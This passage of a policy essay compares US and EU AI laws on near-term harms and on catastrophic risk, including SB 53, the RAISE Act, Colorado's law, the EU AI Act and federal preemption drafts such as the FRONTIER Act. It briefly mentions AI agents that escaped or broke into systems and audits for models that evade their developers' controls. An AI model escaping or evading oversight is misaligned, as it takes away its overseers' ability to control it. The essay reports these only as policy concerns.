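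Companies choose venues as well. Many would rather deal with one federal law, and some have asked for one that overrides the states' laws. The Senate rejected that proposal by 99 votes to 1 in the summer of 2025, as Senator Markey's office (2025) reminded colleagues when it returned that November. Ted Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' commission, uses companies' dislike of varied state rules to argue for federal action. In Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), he asks whether they want regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. On this view, advocates who push for state laws in Sacramento also increase the pressure for a federal one.

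### What passed and what failed

The table shows the best-known American measures on each concern and two less familiar ones that help to explain the pattern.

| Concern | Measure | Decision | Main duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-term: sexual deepfakes | Take It Down Act (federal) | Trump signed it in May 2025 | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a request | In force; the removal duty began in May 2026 |
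| Near-term: discrimination | Colorado AI Act | Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 | Reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters; impact assessments; appeals | Never took effect; a narrower law replaced it and starts in January 2027 |
| Near-term: discrimination and manipulation | Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Governor Greg Abbott signed it in June 2025 | No AI designed to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm | In force since January 2026 |
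| Near-term: children and suicide | California SB 243, on companion chatbots | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025 | Tell users that they are talking to AI; respond to signs of suicidal thinking; extra protection for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Near-term: children | California AB 1064 | Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 | No companion chatbots for minors if the product could foreseeably encourage self-harm or other dangers | Failed |
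| Catastrophic risk | California SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety plans, means of shutdown, outside audits, liability for serious harm | Failed |
| Catastrophic risk | California SB 53 | Newsom signed it in September 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| Catastrophic risk | New York RAISE Act | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Amended in March 2026; starts in January 2027 |

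Both concerns have produced state laws. California enacted SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, on near-term harms, within about two weeks of each other. Only a near-term harm has produced a federal law that imposes substantial duties on private companies. The list is a selection, so the number of rows for each concern doesn't reliably show how many laws it has produced.

Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The earlier bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state's attorney general sue a developer whose negligence led to a disaster. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size regardless of their use, and might give the public false confidence about smaller ones. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended transparency, which became the basis of SB 53. It requires the largest developers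 to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and penalises them if they break their own published commitments, but it lets them decide how much safety is enough.

The RAISE Act changed in a similar way, though after the legislature had passed it. Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. By 2026 two large states had nearly the same law, which makes compliance cheaper and the law easier for Congress or a third state to copy.

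Colorado weakened its law more gradually. Governor Polis signed it with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it. Employers and technology companies said the duties were too heavy. When legislators couldn't agree on changes, they postponed the start date from February to June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced the law with a version that drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. Companies still have to tell people when an automated system influences an important decision about them, explain unfavorable outcomes and offer human review. People rejected by a biased system will be better able to contest the decision, but companies will have less reason to find the bias beforehand.

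The Texas law also covers discrimination, but only if it is intentional. In Deborah Stone's terms, Texas legislators accepted a story of intentional cause, while Colorado legislators accepted one of inadvertent cause. Few companies deliberately build racist hiring systems, so the Texas law will apply to far fewer cases than Colorado's.

In other 2026 sessions, legislators mostly passed laws on near-term harms. Washington and Oregon passed laws on companion chatbots in the spring. California passed a law that stops employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone, a year after Newsom vetoed a broader bill on using AI to manage workers. In Utah, a Republican legislator's bill to require safety plans from frontier developers failed after the White House opposed it.

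### Who supports state AI bills

States were legislating on AI well before ChatGPT, and the early votes show which politicians supported which kind of law. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. It matched more than 1,700 individual votes, cast in 32 final votes between 2019 and 2022, with each legislator's party, ideology and committee.

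Two coders sorted the bills by purpose. They classed a bill as consumer protection if it guarded the public against misuse of AI, prohibited discrimination or promoted equal opportunity. This group included Colorado's 2022 bill on government use of facial recognition. They put every other bill, such as one on a Utah partnership between universities and business, in a second group that was mostly economic development bills.

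On consumer protection bills, Democrats had an estimated 99.8% chance of voting yes, and Republicans had an 84% chance. Conservative legislators were also less likely to vote yes, even after the researchers accounted for party. Neither party nor ideology made a consistent difference on the other bills. Members of the committee that handled a consumer protection bill were more likely to support it, perhaps because they had already been able to change what they disliked.

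The gap between the parties was 16 points, but five out of six Republicans still voted yes. The study covered only bills that reached a final vote, and leaders rarely schedule a vote they expect to lose. Bills that divided the parties more sharply may have died in committee and so been left out of the study.

Parinandi and colleagues also report that AI votes became more partisan over the period, and by 2022 were more so than the average vote. The index behind this claim is odd. If $D_y$ and $D_n$ are Democrats' yes and no votes as shares, and $R_y$ and $R_n$ are the Republicans', the paper defines it as

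$$\frac{\bigl|\,|D_y-D_n|-|R_y-R_n|\,\bigr|}{2}.$$

If every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, both inner terms equal 1 and the index is zero, the same as for a unanimous vote. Without the inner absolute values it would be 1, so they may be a misprint. If the researchers did use the printed formula, the index measured whether one party was more united than the other, and the trend is weak evidence about conflict between them. The estimates for individual votes do not depend on the index.

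In a separate analysis of when states adopt AI laws, higher unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer proposals and adoptions. The researchers suspect that legislators did not want to seem enthusiastic about a technology that voters associate with losing jobs. States with larger economies and those where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers were somewhat more likely to adopt a law, though the evidence for both was weak. A governor's party, a legislature's average ideology and a neighbouring state's example had no clear effect.

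The economic findings need caution. The study uses a single national inflation figure for each year, so anything else that changed in the same years could explain inflation's apparent effect. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut legislative sessions short. In some of the models, bad economic times were associated with more yes votes, although they were associated with less adoption.

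A footnote may be more useful to advocates. The researchers tried to include whether one party controlled both chambers of a legislature, but had to remove the variable because it predicted adoption perfectly. That is less striking than it sounds, because one party controls most state legislatures anyway, but it fits the later laws. Democrats controlled the legislatures that passed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Colorado law, and Republicans controlled the one in Texas. Control of Congress was divided in 2023 and 2024, when its broad AI plans failed.

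The bills in the study were about consumers and growth, so its results cannot show how legislators would divide over extinction.

### The EU's two tracks

The EU addressed both concerns in one law, the AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. One set of rules covers high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending, school admissions and policing. It requires companies to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. Another set covers general-purpose models, whose developers must all provide documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The EU's code of practice for these developers lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as severe risks.

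The Commission's original 2021 proposal organised its rules around how AI is used. Negotiators later added rules on general-purpose models, as those models spread, and kept the high-risk rules. At the drafting stage, attention to powerful models added to the law without displacing its protections against discrimination.

In 2026 the two tracks moved onto different timetables. The high-risk rules, which cover hiring, lending and similar uses, were due to apply from 2 August. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Job applicants in Europe will therefore wait 16 months longer for protection from biased software. But the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models,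 including by fining frontier developers, began on 2 August 2026 as planned, and it soon questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their escaped and intruding agents.

The timing of this delay points to causes other than distraction, although the distraction claim would predict the same outcome. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, well before the break-ins and the September warnings. It said that technical standards were late, so companies could not know exactly how to comply. Several member states had also not appointed the authorities meant to enforce the rules. In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on European competitiveness had influenced the Commission, had called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

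More than 40 European companies had asked for a two-year pause on both tracks, so industry pressure alone doesn't explain why only one was delayed. The general-purpose rules were easier to keep. They had applied since August 2025, most of the leading developers had signed the code of practice, and the Commission could enforce them itself against a small number of mainly American companies. The high-risk rules covered employers, banks and public bodies in 27 countries. Officials might have worked harder on the missing standards if they had not spent time on powerful models, but there is no evidence that they moved staff from one task to the other.

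The same amendment that set back protection against one near-term harm added protection against another. It bans AI apps that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, along with AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) dates the ban's start to 2 December. The new ban would be hard to explain if fear of catastrophe had been crowding out near-term harms in general.

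### Why some measures passed

Identifiable victims helped the deepfake and chatbot laws pass, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act passed without any. Having such victims also doesn't guarantee that a bill becomes law. Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064 on the same day, although both were about children harmed by chatbots. The Take It Down Act passed the House by 409 votes to 2, while the DEFIANCE Act, which would help victims of the same kind of image, stalled there. One difference is that First Lady Melania Trump had campaigned for the Take It Down Act.

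Cost to industry better explains which bills became law. SB 243 requires warnings and a procedure for users in crisis, whereas AB 1064 might have made companies withdraw their chatbots from minors. SB 53 requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 could have made companies liable. Each pair addressed the same concern in the same state under the same governor, and the bill that cost companies less became law. Hochul's amendments and Colorado's replacement law also reduced costs to companies. This pattern hurts both camps, because the duties that companies resist most are often the ones that would change a product.

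The total cost of a rule depends on how many businesses must comply with it. A rule on frontier models affects perhaps a dozen companies, most of which already publish safety plans. A rule on automated decisions affects many more businesses, including local hospitals and banks, and each has a legislator or a minister who will listen to it. That may be why Colorado and the EU both delayed rules on discrimination while rules on frontier models survived. This explanation doesn't require the two concerns to have competed for lawmakers' attention.

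An existing legal tool makes a bill easier to write and cheaper to run. The Take It Down Act relies on criminal courts and the Federal Trade Commission, and the Texas law relies on the state's attorney general. Under SB 53, developers report incidents to California's emergency services office, so legislators did not have to create an agency. But existing tools can also weaken the case for a new law. Opponents of a bill on discrimination can argue that civil rights law already applies, as Khan said it did, even if the agencies responsible have stopped using it for most cases.

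Support in both parties matters most in Congress, where a bill usually needs 60 senators and a willing president. The Take It Down Act could not have passed without it. But bipartisan support alone had not secured a vote on the AI bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they were pressing congressional leaders for one a week after Coxon's post. In a state where one party holds the legislature and the governorship, that party can pass a law on its own, which helps explain why Colorado passed a law on AI discrimination and Congress did not. Even in Colorado, the Democrats who had the votes to pass the law in 2024 would not defend it in its original form once businesses in the state had worked out what it would cost them.

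## When protections are traded or combined in one bill

Congress can override Colorado's law, or any other state's, by passing its own law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. This allows a form of competition that wouldn't show up in a count of hearings. Suppose Congress requires audits of frontier models and, in the same bill, overrides state laws against biased hiring software. Both concerns would have had plenty of attention, but job applicants would have lost a protection so that the audits could pass.

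### The moratorium and the executive order

In the first big attempt at preemption, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's budget bill in May 2025 and offered nothing in exchange. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have broadly stopped states from enforcing laws that restrict AI models or automated decisions, while allowing laws that make AI easier to use. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, called the provision "particularly reckless" in its *Letter Opposing Legislation that Would Ban State Regulation on AI*.

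People worried about discrimination and people worried about catastrophe both stood to lose state laws under the moratorium, so they had the same reason to object. Supporters offered to cut it to five years, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it himself after a compromise with another Republican collapsed.

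Supporters tried again with the annual defence bill and failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An order cannot override a state law by itself, so he told the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation. He criticised Colorado's law on discrimination by name, but told the advisers to leave state child safety laws alone. The administration was thus willing to spare state laws on one near-term harm while opposing a law on another.

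A White House framework in March 2026 proposed a more general rule for which laws states could keep. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that states would keep ordinary laws protecting children and consumers but could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon".

### What the June 2026 draft gave and took away

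Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to work with on preemption. Lori Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced Mythos and its hacking abilities, as Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). On 4 June they released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act.

The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). These developers would have to publish a plan for managing the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced imminent death or serious injury. A licensed outside auditor would check their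 work twice a year, and fines could reach $1 million a day.

In return, for three years states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists three frontier safety laws that the draft would "federalize": California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires audits. Similar federal duties would replace them. California would get no federal replacement for AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, or for the part of SB 942 that requires watermarks on AI-generated media. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that SB 315 would survive, but Trahan's list contradicts this.

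States could still regulate how people use AI. They could also apply general laws on civil rights, privacy and child abuse material, and injured people could still sue under common law, which judges develop case by case.

A rule about using a model can also regulate how it is built. Bullock, who studies the law of catastrophic AI risk, expects courts to consider a state law's practical effect as well as its wording. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A state law against offering chatbots that encourage self-harm might fail for the same reason if a company could comply only by retraining its model. On this reading, the draft would almost certainly override the Texas law on AI and the law that replaced Colorado's,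 and possibly many states' laws on chatbots and children. The draft's exception for activities after a model's release gives those laws a defence, though an uncertain one.

Even a weak legal claim could help a company. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from more than 130 organisations, warns that a state attorney general with a small budget may drop a case rather than spend years arguing about what counts as "development".

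### Who objected

The letter's signers included critics of present harms, among them the AI Now Institute, Public Citizen and several large unions, and also the Alliance for Secure AI, which focuses on catastrophic risk. They acknowledged that the draft had worthwhile provisions, but called the ban on state regulation its heart and the rest "wrapping".

Unions and consumer groups saw little benefit for their members in the draft. The teachers' and flight attendants' unions said "Hard no" to it in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* and called it a giveaway to the AI industry. In the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the “Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026”*, Ben Winters said the draft would create a "weak and convoluted" system while often preventing states from protecting their residents. In Massachusetts, a coalition that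 included the Disability Law Center asked Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

Safety groups liked the federal duties more but also rejected giving up state AI laws in exchange. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to loss of control but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran ads in Massachusetts against a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake".

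Many companies wanted preemption, but not all of them wanted the duties attached to it. NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets. Some conservatives opposed preemption outright, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called it a "non-starter".

### Whether it was a real trade

For people worried about near-term harms, this was a poor exchange. They would have lost at least the two California laws in return for 60 days' notice of mass layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor and a doubling of the maximum fine for bank fraud committed with AI, to $2 million. The draft also put state child safety laws at risk, and Bullock found no child safety provisions in it.

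Protections against catastrophic risk did better, because the federal duties would have been stronger than the state ones in important ways. Bullock cites xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety plan. California cannot realistically make it write a better one, whereas the Commerce Department could have set minimum standards. Illinois requires audits but has no system for licensing auditors, and auditors paid by the developer have a reason to be lenient. Federal rules could have addressed this conflict of interest.

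The audits offered less protection than they appeared to, however. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), the bill text published by the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, would have ended both the audit requirement and the preemption three years after enactment. Since the first audit could come a year after enactment, developers might have faced only two years of audits. Auditors would have been immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct. Bullock adds that the draft left unclear what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. The bill would also have replaced New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with the 15-day one.

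Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety but judged that, as written, it would do more harm than good. His main reason was that it would block laws that states might otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more dangerous.

How much that loss matters depends on what states would do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that they have so far passed only modest laws on frontier models, close to existing industry practice. If that continues, safety groups would lose less from preemption than they fear. But Bullock expects states to pass stronger laws as the risks become harder to deny, and states have passed AI laws more easily than Congress has.

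The draft gave up some protections against near-term harms in exchange for stronger ones against catastrophe. But most safety groups that commented rejected the exchange, even though it favoured their own concern. Companies and Republicans who wanted fewer state laws had pushed for it, and Trahan agreed in return for the duties on frontier developers.

### Two later versions

Trahan and Obernolte revised the draft over seven weeks and introduced its frontier safety part as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need a yearly compliance audit. Those with at least $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed organisation to assess continually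 whether their precautions were adequate. The Commerce Department could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one.

The new preemption clause covered only transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. It exempted laws protecting minors, rules on the use of AI and general laws. Trahan's office says the clause bars "new" state obligations, but the office also names existing laws, including SB 53, as the clause's targets. A court might have to decide what happens to those laws.

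This was close to the one-for-one exchange that Bullock had asked for, and it changed some minds. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the June draft because of its preemption clause but endorsed the new bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also praised the narrower preemption. Trahan's office had good reason to publicise favourable reactions, but Public Knowledge's change of position suggests that in June it had objected to the extent of the preemption, not to regulating catastrophic risk.

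In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Carson still objected that preemption would start immediately, although a market for auditors would take years to develop, and that preemption would no longer expire. He also disliked the test for acceptable precautions, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer, which profits from releasing the model, would make that judgement first.

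The Senate draft that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September went further in the duties it would place on developers. The senators were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their most advanced products to prevent catastrophe. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which ones. All of this comes from Reuters' sources, as Stan relates in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026).

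Stan also reports that Cruz had cancelled a committee markup (a session for amending and voting on bills) planned for before the August recess. Cruz said he wanted to focus on child safety. If that was the real reason, a near-term harm took time from catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts.

| Proposal | Federal duties on catastrophic risk | State laws suspended | State laws spared | Duration |
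|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Most laws restricting AI | General laws; laws that make AI easier to use | Ten years, later five |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits twice a year | Laws specifically regulating model development | Laws on the use of AI; general laws; common law | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Transparency, audit and reporting duties for catastrophic risk | Laws on the use of AI, on minors and on state purchasing; general laws | No end date |
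| Senate draft, September 2026 | Duty of care; power to block a release | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |

### Backing the same measure for different reasons

Groups can also put protections against near-term harms and catastrophic risk into one measure. Stix and Maas recommend doing this through an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people who face an urgent practical problem but cannot settle an underlying dispute agree on what to do and leave the reasons aside. For example, countries with very different religions and political systems adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without agreeing on why people have rights.

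In AI policy, Stix and Maas suggest rules on disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that others could misuse. One group might support a disinformation rule to protect the next election, while another might support it because it thinks a society that cannot agree on facts will handle advanced AI badly.

They also warn that an agreement may break down when circumstances change, since the parties never discussed its limits, and that it may cut short a debate that would have led them to a better policy. Worst of all, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which requires nothing of anyone. A useful test is therefore whether both groups would still support a measure after reading its definitions.

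Incident reporting passes this test only if "incident" is defined broadly. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report events such as the theft of a model, loss of control or a catastrophe, and the break-in at Hugging Face would probably count. They would not have to report a teenager's suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, or a hiring model that wrongly rejected thousands of women. The EU's AI Act sets a wider duty for high-risk systems, counting deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights as serious incidents, but the EU has postponed those rules.

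Independent audits raise a similar problem. A specialist auditing for catastrophic risk might test whether a model helps people make weapons or tries to evade its developer's controls. Someone auditing for bias has to compare how the software treats different groups, often at the employer or bank that uses it. Few auditors could do both well. But both camps have an interest in auditors' independence and access to records. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the only evidence of unequal treatment by an algorithm may be in records that developers control. The June draft gave auditors access to such records but exempted their reports from freedom of information requests, so a rejected applicant could not have used the reports.

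Whistleblower protection is a better fit, because a law can protect employees without ranking the dangers they report. The June draft's version, however, addressed a near-term concern better than catastrophic risk. It protected people who told officials about violations of federal law involving AI, so it would have covered a bank employee who reported illegal discrimination by lending software, but might not have covered an engineer who thought a lawful training run was dangerous. Bullock prefers Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which also covers reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security.

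The draft might have given whistleblowers more protection than Bullock thinks. It refers to a civil service law that protects federal employees who disclose such dangers, and a court could conceivably extend that protection to company staff, but few engineers would risk their jobs on that reading. The FRONTIER Act had no route for whistleblowers, according to Carson's group, even though protecting them may be the easiest measure for both camps to support.

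Liability appeals to both camps too, but it works much better for ordinary harms. A family can sue a chatbot company, receive damages and give other companies a reason to be careful. A company cannot pay more than it owns, however. If $p$ is the probability of a disaster, $H$ the damage and $A$ the company's assets, the most it can expect to pay is

$$p \times \min(H, A).$$

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $300 billion. The expected damage is $20 billion, but the developer's expected liability is at most $3 billion. The developer therefore has too little reason to prevent the disaster, and nobody could sue after human extinction. People worried about catastrophe can support liability as a partial measure, but they also need duties that apply before anything goes wrong.

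### Where the remedies separate

Limits on training frontier models are the hardest measure for people worried about near-term harms and people worried about catastrophic risk to share. For someone who expects a more capable system to escape control, stopping its development may be the only adequate remedy, but that does little for a person whom existing software has wrongly rejected for a flat. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, and a limit at that threshold would not affect most hiring and facial recognition software. A ban on police facial recognition, in turn, would not help keep an advanced model under control.

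Some people outside the safety camp could still want a pause. Bernie Sanders, who has long campaigned for workers, is a sponsor of the proposed pause in advanced AI, and unions might welcome a delay in job losses. But this would be the kind of fragile agreement Stix and Maas describe. A union satisfied with retraining money and severance pay could drop its support, while people worried about extinction would want the pause to continue until researchers knew how to control the systems.

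When remedies differ this much, one bill can include a remedy for each concern. For example, a bill could combine the two Democratic proposals of 7 October 2026, a House draft on liability and a Senate framework on catastrophic risks. Lawmakers would not have to give up either one, because lawsuits come after a harm and precautions against catastrophe have to come before it. Combining the proposals would save floor time, but it would also unite the opponents of both.

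House Democrats' plans from November would also avoid the June bargain, by keeping state laws that are stronger than the federal law. Federal law would set a minimum, as it does for medical privacy. Demand Progress had asked for this in the letter it organised. California could keep experimenting with rules on frontier safety, and Colorado with rules on discrimination, whichever Congress chose to address first.

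Such a bill would be hard to enact. Companies that want relief from differing state laws would gain nothing from a federal floor and would have one more set of rules to follow. Trump has repeatedly asked for a single national standard and could veto anything else. Democrats may therefore have to choose between a floor that cannot become law and accepting some preemption. The FRONTIER Act's approach, which overrides state laws only on subjects the federal law covers, would at least keep protections for children and job applicants from being traded away.

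### Whether the rift caused the inaction

Stix and Maas warned in 2021 that division would reduce AI researchers' influence. If each camp tried to win officials' attention from the other, officials might come to see them as rival interest groups instead of a community of experts.

They offer three precedents. In 1975, biologists worried about recombinant DNA met at Asilomar in California and set shared safety standards, which helped ground the later policy debate. Scientists who agreed that missile defences would be destabilising helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. In nanotechnology, by contrast, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley quarrelled publicly in 2003, and researchers may have missed a chance to interest politicians in responsible development.

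These cases make the warning plausible but can't show how much unity matters. The missile treaty also needed two governments that wanted to avoid an expensive arms race. Nanotechnology had no disaster to put it on the agenda, so lawmakers might have neglected it even if Drexler and Smalley had agreed.

The record on AI gives the claim limited support. The camps have worked together to oppose proposals such as the June draft, and the moratorium threatened them both. They have also agreed on some general aims. The AFL-CIO, Data & Society and the Future of Life Institute all signed a joint statement, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that calls for a strong federal framework. Agreeing that a bill is bad is easier than writing a better one, because opponents do not have to settle which camp's harms take priority.

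But agreement has not been enough to pass a broad law. The FRONTIER Act had sponsors from both parties and support from consumer and safety advocates. It still had to go through two House committees, as LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records, in a summer before an election and with a president opposed to mandatory rules. California, however, passed separate laws on chatbots and frontier models despite disagreement.

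The rift could do more damage during negotiations over preemption, because a sponsor who wins over one camp has less need to protect the laws the other cares about. Safety groups could have accepted such a deal in the June draft, but the most prominent of them refused it.
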